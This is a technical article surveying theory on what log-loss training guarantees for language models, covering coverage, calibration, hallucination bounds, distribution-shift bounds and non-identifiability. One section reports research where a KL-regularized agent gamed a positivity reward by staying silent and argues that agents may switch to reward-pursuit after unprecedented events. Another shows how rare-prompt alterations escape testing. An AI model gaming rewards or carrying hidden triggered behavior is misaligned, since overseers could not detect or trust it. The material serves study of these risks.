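The two imaginary models with a divergence of 10 nats differ in how the log ratio $\ln(P/\hat p)$ varies from text to text. KL divergence is only the mean of this ratio. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study its tail instead. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from the data, they define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

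the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. Despite the name, a low value is good. The model with the stray symbol makes every clean 1,000-token text about 23,000 times too rare, so its profile is 1 for $N$ up to that number and 0 beyond it. The other model's profile is 0.01 for any practical $N$.

Coverage matters in best-of-$N$ sampling, where a developer draws $N$ answers and keeps the best one according to a checker. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed. Reinforcement learning also seems to need some coverage, since it can reinforce only answers the model sometimes produces, but the exact condition is unknown.

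Low KL divergence implies good coverage through the inequality

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat p)}{\ln(N/e)} \qquad (N > e).$$

This bound is too weak to be useful for long texts. With 10 nats of divergence, getting the right-hand side down to 10% requires an $N$ of about $7\times10^{43}$. However, training can achieve good coverage even when the divergence is large. For example, a sample of 500 observations may not include an event with probability 1 in 1,000. The best-fitting model then gives the event probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite, but the model leaves only 0.1% of the data uncovered. This happens because coverage measures only whether the model misses a response, while divergence also depends on how badly it does.

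The general proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model makes a fraction $c$ of the responses $N$ times too rare, its loss is at least $\ln N$ nats higher on each of them, or about $cn\ln N$ nats higher over $n$ training examples. Chance gains on the other examples can offset only a limited amount of this, and that limit depends on the richness of the model class but not explicitly on response length. If the true distribution is in the class, it has a lower training loss than the model with poor coverage, so training won't choose that model. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter class in which the KL divergence grows in proportion to response length for any learner confined to the class, while coverage stays nearly independent of length.

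The same pattern appeared in models trained on a graph-reasoning task, where the final divergence grew with problem length but coverage did not. In one run, divergence kept improving while coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have been a poor choice for best-of-$N$. The theorem describes the model with the lowest possible training loss, which real training may not find. Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent can have coverage that worsens with length, although rescaling the descent steps fixes this in the simple models analyzed.

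The coverage principle depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is again realizability, although coverage seems to tolerate its failure better than KL divergence does. The second is that the training data already contain good answers to the task. Suppose 10% of the responses in the data are correct and the model fails to cover 1% of all responses. The uncovered responses might all be correct, so the failure rate on the task could be 10%. If only one in a million responses is correct, the same coverage guarantees nothing about the task. The principle can therefore explain why post-training brings out abilities already present in the data, but it gives no assurance about tasks nobody has written good answers to. Even where it applies, it shows only that sampling can produce good answers, and identifying them requires a reliable checker.

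### Calibration

Log loss also penalizes miscalibration in short answers. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Suppose only 60% of them are. Lowering the probability of the top answer from 70% to 60% on those questions, and raising the others in proportion, would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. If training has reached a minimum of the loss with respect to simple adjustments like this, no miscalibration of this kind remains.

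In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that, on a given distribution of questions, a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment that depends on that confidence alone would lower the loss. They group answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that pretraining leaves no such adjustment when a small addition to the network could predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers will be distributed.

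The evidence comes from more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Each evaluation sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%. This fits the conjecture, because the answer is hard for a model to predict before it finishes reasoning.

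Post-training often undid the calibration, usually by making models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned by imitation were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Unlike pretraining and imitation, preference training does not minimize log loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions also show worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

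These findings concern short final answers, so they don't conflict with the drift in long texts. A calibrated model can still be useless. For example, a model that gives each of four options 25% on every question is calibrated if A, B, C and D are correct equally often. The argument applies to the distribution on which training minimized the loss, so it doesn't extend to prompts absent from the training data.

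### Why calibrated base models make errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that calibration has a price. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training data contain no errors. They then use the model as a classifier that accepts a text if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ be this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of training text and randomly chosen errors. The probability $\mathrm{err}$ that the model generates an error satisfies

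$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is now a measure of miscalibration: the difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat p$ give to the set of accepted texts.

Each error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ under the model, so the model generates such errors at least as often as the classifier accepts a random error. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid text. Because the model is calibrated, it gives rejected texts about as much total probability as the data do. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ under the model, so the valid ones together have at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the model's probability on rejected texts must therefore be on errors.

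No classifier can tell unseen true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This share is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of the probability that the next fact will be new. If this share is 20% in a sample of 100 million birthday statements, the full formula gives an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% confidence.

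This result applies to base models and doesn't make errors inevitable for assistants. A program that looks up answers in a table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs, though it is a poor model of text. Post-training can make a model more like this program, but the model then becomes less calibrated to the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage models from answering "I don't know", because nine of the ten they examined give no credit for it.

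Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler condition. They call the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data its innovation rate, $g$. In their setting there are at most $K$ true statements and a far larger number $U$ of unseen ones, each equally likely to be true given the data. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the model then generates false statements at a rate of at least

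$$g\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta U}\right).$$

If $K/U$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Giving up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops producing new statements, and more training data doesn't weaken the bound.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data. Das and Srivastava found that new statements and errors rose together in models that only count short word sequences in about 2,350 customer reviews. Such models can hardly generalize, so the experiment is weak evidence about large networks.

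### Matching text and giving true answers

At the minimum of log loss, $\hat p$ equals $P$, so the objective supports the claim that the model's probabilities match the training data on average. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish this from two other things a user may want. One set of probabilities can't always satisfy all three. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers report heads in 80% of their stories about it. A perfect language model completes such a story with heads 80% of the time. A user who asks for the chance of heads wants 60%. A user who asks for the best guess wants heads every time, because that maximizes the expected number of correct guesses.

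A model can predict text well and still be wrong about ordinary facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the color of a yellow one. Training on more text of the same kind would make the model better at predicting what people write about bananas without correcting how it describes their color.

Minimizing prediction loss doesn't favor helpfulness or any other goal. The training data include textbooks, advertisements and letters from swindlers, and a model with the lowest possible loss would continue each the way such texts usually continue, even when the continuation is fraudulent.

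## How guarantees weaken as inputs diverge from the training data

The theorems so far concern text from the training distribution $P$. Bounding the risk under the deployment distribution $Q$ also requires a measure of how far $Q$ is from $P$. Possible measures differ in how fast the guarantee weakens and in what we must know to compute them.

### The largest density ratio

The density ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ is how many times likelier an input $x$ is in deployment than in training. Suppose the right answer to each input stays the same, so that a fixed model's loss $\ell(x)$ on it does too. Then

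$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) \le M\,R_P(f),$$

where $M$ is the largest density ratio. Deployment risk is at most $M$ times training risk.

Suppose a model's only errors are on questions about one rare disease, which it always gets wrong. These questions make up one millionth of the training text, so the training risk is one in a million. A specialist clinic then adopts the model, and 20% of its questions are about the disease. If its other questions resemble the rest of the training text, $M$ is 200,000 and the bound is 20%, which is exactly the clinic's error rate. The inequality therefore can't be improved without further assumptions. But the bound can easily be vacuous. If the model also gets 1% of all other questions wrong, the clinic's error rate is 20.8%, while the bound is about 2,000, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

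Pretraining does little to prevent this weakness, because an excess loss of 10 nats on the disease questions would raise the model's average training loss by only 0.00001 nats.

For long texts, $M$ is usually very large because the probability ratios of the individual tokens multiply. If each token of a 200-token text is 5% more likely in deployment than in training, given the tokens before it, the whole text is about 17,000 times more likely.

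The chi-squared divergence is less sensitive to a few extreme inputs because it averages the squared ratio, $\chi^2(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1$. For losses between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $R_Q(f) \le \sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,R_P(f)}$. In the clinic example, $\chi^2+1$ is about 40,000, so the bound is again 0.2 if the model errs only on the disease. If the model also errs on 1% of everything else, the bound rises to 20. This is lower than the earlier 2,000 but still uninformative, since the loss can't exceed 1.

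### A bound from the KL divergence

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs, so large ratios count for much less. Let $E$ be any set of inputs, such as those on which the model makes a serious error. Then

$$Q(E) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/P(E))}.$$

For the proof, write $q = Q(E)$ and $p = P(E)$. Sorting all inputs into just two groups, inside and outside $E$, can only lower the divergence, so

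$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \ge q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \ge q\ln\frac1p - \ln 2.$$

The last step holds because $q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is at least $-\ln 2$ and $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$ is at least 0. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves the same inequality in bits and gives an example in which the two sides become equal in the limit.

The table gives the resulting limits on $Q(E)$.

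| Training probability of $E$ | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.25 | 0.82 | no limit |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

With a divergence of 5 nats, an error that occurs on one in a million training inputs could occur on up to 41% of deployment inputs. This limit is nearly tight, since solving the first inequality in the proof exactly also gives 41%. The limit falls slowly as the error becomes rarer in training, because it depends on the logarithm of the error's training probability. To halve the limit, that probability has to fall from one in a million to one in a trillion.

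A difference of 5 nats from the training distribution is small. The clinic differs by only about 2.3 nats, even though a fifth of its questions are of a kind that rarely occurs in training. In a 100-token text, an average difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats.

### When the right answers may change too

Both bounds assume that right answers stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop this assumption for classifiers that answer yes or no. For every classifier $f$ in a class $H$,

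$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + D + \lambda.$$

The distance $D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the two disagree under $Q$ and how often they disagree under $P$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains, which is the smallest value of $R_P(g) + R_Q(g)$ for any $g$ in $H$.

The proof compares $f$ with that best classifier, $g$. Under $Q$, $f$ can err only where $g$ errs or where the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_Q(g)$ plus their rate of disagreement under $Q$. That rate is at most $D$ higher than their rate of disagreement under $P$, which is at most $R_P(f) + R_P(g)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

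A developer can estimate $D$ from unlabeled inputs alone by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger $D$ is. This works well for simple classes. For a class as flexible as large neural networks, $D$ is probably close to 1 whenever a network can tell the two kinds of text apart, because two networks could then agree on nearly all the training text and disagree on nearly all the deployment text. Sampling error is also a problem. If the class had a VC dimension of a billion, the developer would need about 900 billion inputs from each domain to bring the theorem's margin of error for $D$ below 1.

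Unlabeled data alone is not enough to estimate $\lambda$. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) notes that this requires labeled data from both domains. Suppose a classifier marks hospital notes that concern neurological disease. At one hospital "MS" stands for multiple sclerosis, and at another it stands for morphine sulfate. The notes could read exactly the same at both, so that $D$ is zero, and the classifier could be perfect at the first hospital and wrong about every "MS" note at the second. Discovering this requires checking answers at the second hospital. Anyone with enough labeled deployment data can apply Hoeffding's inequality to it directly and doesn't need the bound.

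Most later bounds also contain a term that can't be estimated. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists about two dozen groups of results and marks about two thirds of them as having such a term.

A better learning method can't get around the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study learners that see labeled training data but only unlabeled deployment data. They prove that even when the right answers don't change, neither a small $D$ nor a small $\lambda$ alone guarantees success. In one example, training and deployment points alternate along a line, and the right answer is 0 for every training point and 1 for every deployment point. No point has two different answers, so the right answers are unchanged. Any interval contains about the same share of the training points as of the deployment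 points, so $D$ is tiny for classifiers that split the line at a threshold. Yet the classifier that is perfect in training is wrong on almost every deployment point.

### Reweighting the training data

A developer can use the density ratio $w(x)$ to correct for the shift instead of accepting a loose bound. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training or test example by $w(x)$. The average of the weighted losses estimates $R_Q(f)$, since $R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell(x)]$. For this to work, the developer has to know the ratio at every example, the right answer for a given input must be the same under both distributions, and $P$ must give some probability to everything that occurs under $Q$.

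Even with the exact ratio, the estimate can be very poor. In the clinic example, a sample of 10,000 training inputs has a 99% chance of containing no question about the disease. The weighted estimate would then be 0%, although the true error rate is 20%. A sample would need 100 million inputs to contain about 100 such questions.

Importance weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found across a range of networks and datasets that the weights matter early on, but that their influence fades with further training if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Once a network gets every example right with high confidence, all the losses are close to zero, so multiplying them by different weights changes little. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting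 for deep learning*, explain the effect mathematically. Penalizing large network weights restores some of the influence, but how much depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the density ratio. The finding probably applies less to pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero, than to fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

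Distributionally robust training doesn't require the developer to know $Q$ exactly. The developer chooses a set $U$ of distributions and looks for the model whose worst risk over the set is lowest:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q' \in U}\ R_{Q'}(f).$$

The guarantee holds if the deployment distribution belongs to $U$, so the developer needs to know how large the shift might be and what form it might take.

Suppose $U$ contains every distribution within 5 nats of $P$. The model that fails only on the rare disease then has a worst-case error of 41%, compared with one in a million under $P$, so training on the worst case heavily penalizes that failure. But it penalizes failure on any other millionth of the text just as heavily, and a model of limited size may have to become worse at common inputs to improve on all the rare ones. A smaller set avoids this problem but may not contain the clinic's distribution.

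A set defined by KL or chi-squared divergence contains no distribution with inputs outside the support of $P$. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and sets based on it can include new inputs. The developer must then assume something about losses on inputs that never occurred in training, usually that similar inputs have similar losses.

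### Variables missing from the data

Both methods rely on a description of the inputs, which for language is normally a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens if the shift involves something these numbers leave out, such as a detail of the text that they don't capture or a fact about the writer that isn't in the text.

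Their starting point is an estimate of deployment risk that combines importance weights with a second model that predicts the loss. They prove that omitted variables can bias this estimate by at most

$$\rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The data determine two of the factors: $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the loss, and $\nu$, the root mean square of the estimated density ratio. The other three depend on the missing variables. $C_Y$ measures how much those variables would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ measures how much they would change the density ratio, and $\rho$ measures how strongly these two effects are correlated. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\nu$ is 1.1, the possible bias is 4 percentage points when the product of the three unknown factors is 0.1, and 22 points when it is 0.5.

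Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They used MATH, a public set of competition problems that the model had probably seen, to represent the training data. For deployment, they used MATH-Perturb, which alters the problems either superficially or in a way that changes how to solve them. The standard estimate was too optimistic in both cases, and the gap was larger when the method of solution changed. Most of the models that supplied the descriptions hardly distinguished the original problems from the harder variants, giving a $\nu^2$ close to 1, the value for identical distributions. A small estimated divergence can therefore mean that the description doesn't capture the shift.

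The bound can also serve as a training objective. On two text-rating tasks, increasing the allowance for omitted variables improved results in deployment up to a point and then made them worse. The best value for the product of the unknown factors was about 0.8 on one task and 0.06 on the other, so there is no obvious default. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing it by hiding some known features and measuring how much they matter. This is sensible, but it assumes the missing variables are about as important as the hidden ones.

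### New tasks in the prompt

During in-context learning, a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A user can then give it a task that was rare or absent in pretraining. The theorems on this kind of shift concern small mathematical problems, mainly regression, where the model predicts a number from examples of an unknown function.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study a transformer pretrained on random regression tasks and then used on tasks from another distribution. Its expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most

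$$4B\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}} + 2S.$$

Here $B$ is the largest value the unknown functions can take, $\chi^2$ is the divergence of the new task distribution from the pretraining one, and $\mathcal{E}$ is how much worse the transformer does on pretraining tasks than the best possible predictor. $S$ is that predictor's error on the new tasks. A divergence of 99 makes the first term 10 times larger than it would be with no shift, which can be offset by pretraining until $\mathcal{E}$ is 100 times smaller.

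Ma and colleagues bound $S$ for every task in the pretraining support, so as the prompt gets longer, the bound falls at the same rate whichever of these tasks are common in deployment. For functions of one variable with a smoothness of 2, ten times as many examples divide the bound by about 6. The result requires a large enough transformer and enough pretraining data, but Ma and colleagues don't state how much is enough. The result also doesn't cover tasks outside the support, and they name a shift in support as one case where fine-tuning may still help.

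Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, give a guarantee that covers new tasks outside the support of the pretraining distribution but weakens with their distance from it. They prove that a fixed predictor's risk on two task distributions differs by at most a constant $C$ times the Wasserstein distance between them. If every new task closely resembles some pretraining task, the guarantee weakens only slightly, even if no new task is identical to a pretraining task.

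The constant $C$ depends on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change when the prompt changes slightly. If the loss changes no faster than its inputs and the output can change up to 10 times as fast as the prompt, $C$ is about 24. A distance of 0.05 can then raise the risk by as much as 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. For deep networks, this sensitivity is usually bounded by multiplying the sensitivities of the layers. If each of 24 layers could double a difference, the product would be about 17 million. The theorem also depends on a notion of distance that suits numerical tasks better than language tasks, because two English instructions can differ by a single "not" and have opposite meanings.

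### Post-training as a shift in outputs

Post-training changes the distribution of a model's outputs even if the prompts stay the same. The developer controls this shift through the KL penalty for drifting from the base model and can measure it because both models assign an explicit probability to every answer.

The bounds above apply with the post-trained model $\pi$ in place of $Q$ and the base model $\pi_0$ in place of $P$. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, rewards that span a range of $10\beta$ can make an answer at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times likelier than it was under the base model. If the measured divergence is 5 nats and the base model gives a kind of answer a probability of one in a million, the post-trained model gives it at most 41%. An answer that is impossible under the base model stays impossible as long as the divergence is finite, but language models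 give almost every string some tiny probability. The penalty therefore limits how much the model can change, but a moderate divergence budget still allows rare behavior to become common.

The penalty also keeps the model close to the base model, not to the people whose writing the base model imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model's divergence from those people can be unlimited. Suppose careful people never take some action and the base model takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the base model is only 0.01 nats, so the base model predicts them very well. A post-trained model identical to the base model incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

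The main theorem concerns novel situations and an idealized base model, a Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people act, with more weight for shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts whatever actions earn high reward. The two fit all the data before the event equally well, so if the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight relative to the original is still about $2^{-\Delta}$ when the event occurs.

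An agent trained by reinforcement learning can imitate people until something simple and unprecedented happens, then switch to pursuing reward. The switch adds at most about $\Delta\ln 2$ nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent continues afterwards. With $\Delta = 100$ that is 69 nats, while a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a run of 100,000 tokens. More examples of human behavior hardly help, because they only make simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

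No real network is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the theorem doesn't show that a deployed model will fail this way. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget.

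With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent, and the student did too. The first few silences used much of the budget, but they made further silence predictable, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to students with repeated silence that often. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

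The experiment involved only a handful of training runs and no unprecedented event, and the behavior was harmless. But it shows that a small initial divergence from the base model can lastingly change an agent's behavior, so a low average divergence per token is poor evidence that the model still behaves like the base model. Cohen and colleagues propose penalizing divergence from a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

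### Why nobody can compute the divergence

Neither input distribution has a known formula, unlike the output distributions. The best available estimate of $P$ is a language model's probabilities, which are least reliable for rare text because errors on it hardly affect the training loss. $Q$ describes requests that people haven't made yet, some of which will be responses to the model's answers.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can use $N$ samples to certify with high confidence that a KL divergence is larger than $\ln N$, even if it can sample from both distributions. A trillion samples can certify a divergence of at most 27.6 nats. Two sources that differ by 0.1 nats per token are 100 nats apart over 1,000 tokens, and certifying that would take about $10^{43}$ samples.

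A safety guarantee requires proof that the divergence between training and deployment inputs is small, and no sample is large enough to prove this. Suppose one deployment input in a million is of a kind that has zero probability in training. The KL divergence is then infinite, but a sample of 10,000 deployment inputs has a 99% chance of containing no inputs of that kind. Because such divergences can't be estimated from samples, Ben-David and colleagues restricted their distance to differences that a limited class of classifiers can detect. This makes the distance measurable for simple classes, but the bound then includes $\lambda$, and estimating $\lambda$ requires labeled examples from deployment.

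## What the training loss leaves undetermined

The bounds so far assume a model with low loss on the training distribution. Many models can have the same loss, even with unlimited data, and they may behave differently in deployment. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the data and the loss don't identify a single model.

### Prompts that never occur in training

A language model's expected log loss on a text of $T$ tokens is

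$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{x_{<t}} P(x_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[-\ln \hat p(X_t\mid x_{<t})\,\big|\,x_{<t}\big],$$

where the inner sum runs over all possible beginnings $x_{<t}$. Each beginning counts in proportion to its training probability, so a beginning with probability zero drops out. Take a model with the lowest possible loss and replace everything it would write after such a beginning. Its expected loss stays exactly the same. More training data can't distinguish the two models, and neither can a held-out test, because the beginning never appears in either.

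If a prompt $x$ has zero probability under the training distribution $P$, then $P$ doesn't define a correct continuation $y$, because the conditional probability $P(y\mid x) = P(x,y)/P(x)$ is zero divided by zero. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* that several different sets of conditional probabilities give the same distribution over whole texts. A user may know how the model should respond, but that knowledge doesn't come from $P$.

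This argument concerns only the loss. A real network can't change one continuation in isolation, because its parameters affect all its outputs. Training on ordinary prompts therefore influences how the network handles impossible ones, but the direction depends on the architecture and the training method. Both are sources of inductive bias, which is whatever makes training produce one model rather than another that fits equally well.

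### Prompts that almost never occur

For language, the realistic case is a prompt with very low but nonzero probability. Suppose someone alters a model on a set of prompts with a total probability of $10^{-9}$, raising the loss on each by 20 nats. The expected loss rises by only $2\times10^{-8}$ nats per prompt, but on the affected prompts the usual answer is about 485 million times less likely, so the model practically never gives it.

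A tester who has both versions can compare them prompt by prompt, but needs about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance of including one where they differ. A tester who has only the altered version must notice that its average loss is slightly too high. If losses vary by about 1 nat from prompt to prompt, that takes around $10^{16}$ prompts. The same difficulty arises in training, since a billion documents would contain about one prompt from the set. Yet if such prompts make up 1% of deployment traffic, all of those requests get the altered behavior.

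### An experiment with two rules

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that theorists should look beyond test loss, because large models already come close to minimizing it and can still differ in ways that matter. They demonstrate this with a small transformer trained on strings such as aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b.

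Mészáros and colleagues tested the model on every eight-symbol prompt. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin a valid string, so the others have zero training probability. A prompt that starts with abaa breaks the rule about order, but the model can still equalize the numbers of a's and b's by adding the right symbols. Models trained in the ordinary way did so 43.7% of the time on average over 20 random seeds, ranging from 33.9% to 62.9%. Untrained networks never did, and the researchers calculate that picking symbols at random would succeed 15.4% of the time.

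Reizinger and colleagues also trained models with an extra loss term on invalid prompts. In one version the extra examples had equal numbers of a's and b's, and in the other the numbers differed by one.

| Training | Validation loss | Equal numbers on invalid prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Pushed toward the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |
| Pushed away from the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |

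The losses are close but not identical, and the models that kept the rule best also had the lowest loss. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the case of exactly equal losses, which the proof above does. It shows that one architecture can behave in all three ways at nearly the same loss, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce the worst behavior, since none of the 20 ordinary runs scored below 33.9%.

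Mészáros and colleagues extended the test to six artificial languages and five architectures. One language consists of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, had similar test losses on it (0.273 and 0.266), and both followed the bracket rule on at least 96% of ordinary prompts. On prompts that broke the rule for parentheses, the transformers still nested the square brackets correctly 98% of the time, and the LSTMs 54%. The transformers did much worse than the LSTMs on a language that requires an even number of a's, but they also failed on its ordinary prompts, so that result is little evidence of how they handle new situations. These accuracies are the highest reached, averaged over five runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. Later experiments with other kinds of data also found different behavior at equal loss.

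### Losing in-context learning at almost no cost

Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can lose the ability to learn in context while staying arbitrarily close to the training distribution. They use a setting from Xie and others (2022), in which each task corresponds to a hidden Markov model, a random process with unobserved states that generates the documents for that task. A perfect predictor of such documents can infer the task from a prompt with enough examples and then answer a new question correctly.

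For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any sufficiently large number $n$ of examples, there is another model whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$ but whose top answer is wrong. This model has the same probabilities as the training distribution except after texts that have the exact form of $n$ examples and a question. After those texts, the probabilities of the two most likely answers are moved to just either side of their average, with their order reversed. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.449 and 0.451.

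The change adds at most about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on each affected text. The probability that a document has the required form is at most $c^n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ is some constant below 1. With $c = 0.5$ and 30 examples, the divergence is below $10^{-9}$ nats.

The proof uses a different altered model for each $n$. This is a minor limitation, because also altering the answers for all larger numbers of examples would multiply the bound by only $1/(1-c)$. The size of $c$ matters more, because long lists of examples are less rare in real text than in the calculation above. A page with twenty questions and answers quite probably continues with another. With $c = 0.99$, it would take about 2,100 examples to get an equally small bound.

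Real language models learn in context, including small ones whose loss is well above the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, since a low loss alone doesn't imply in-context learning.

### Equal outputs from different weights

Two models can also agree on every input and still respond differently to further training. For example, a model that computes $w_1w_2x$ gives $4x$ with weights $(2,2)$ or $(4,1)$. A small gradient step changes the product $w_1w_2$ in proportion to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 8 for the first pair of weights and 17 for the second, so the second model changes about twice as fast.

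Transformers with the same pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), cited by Reizinger and colleagues, embedded a small transformer in a larger one so that the larger one gave the same outputs. Training the larger network in the ordinary way led to the same pretraining loss but different weights, and the two versions' accuracies differed by 10% after fine-tuning. A guarantee about a base model's outputs therefore doesn't determine how the model will respond to post-training.

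Models with nearly the same outputs can have very different internal representations, so findings about one model's representations may not apply to another's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models that differ in this way despite a small KL divergence between their output distributions.

### Learning without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the argument from particular models to every method of learning. Suppose three inputs are missing from the training data and each has a yes-or-no answer. Eight sets of answers are then consistent with the data. A model's prediction for any one of these inputs is correct in four of the eight sets, so its average accuracy across them is 50%. Wolpert (1996) proved more generally that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples if all possible sets of answers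 count equally. In another version of the theorem, every learner has some task on which it probably does badly, although a different learner would be perfect.

Counting all sets of answers equally means assuming that past examples are no guide to new ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are not like this. If 1,000 yes-or-no answers are random, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the data can generate them is at most about one in 500,000, but trained networks can substantially compress the labels of many real datasets. The no free lunch theorem's average therefore gives almost all its weight to problems that nobody encounters. This argument does not show whether a preference for simple models is enough to make up for what the data leave open.

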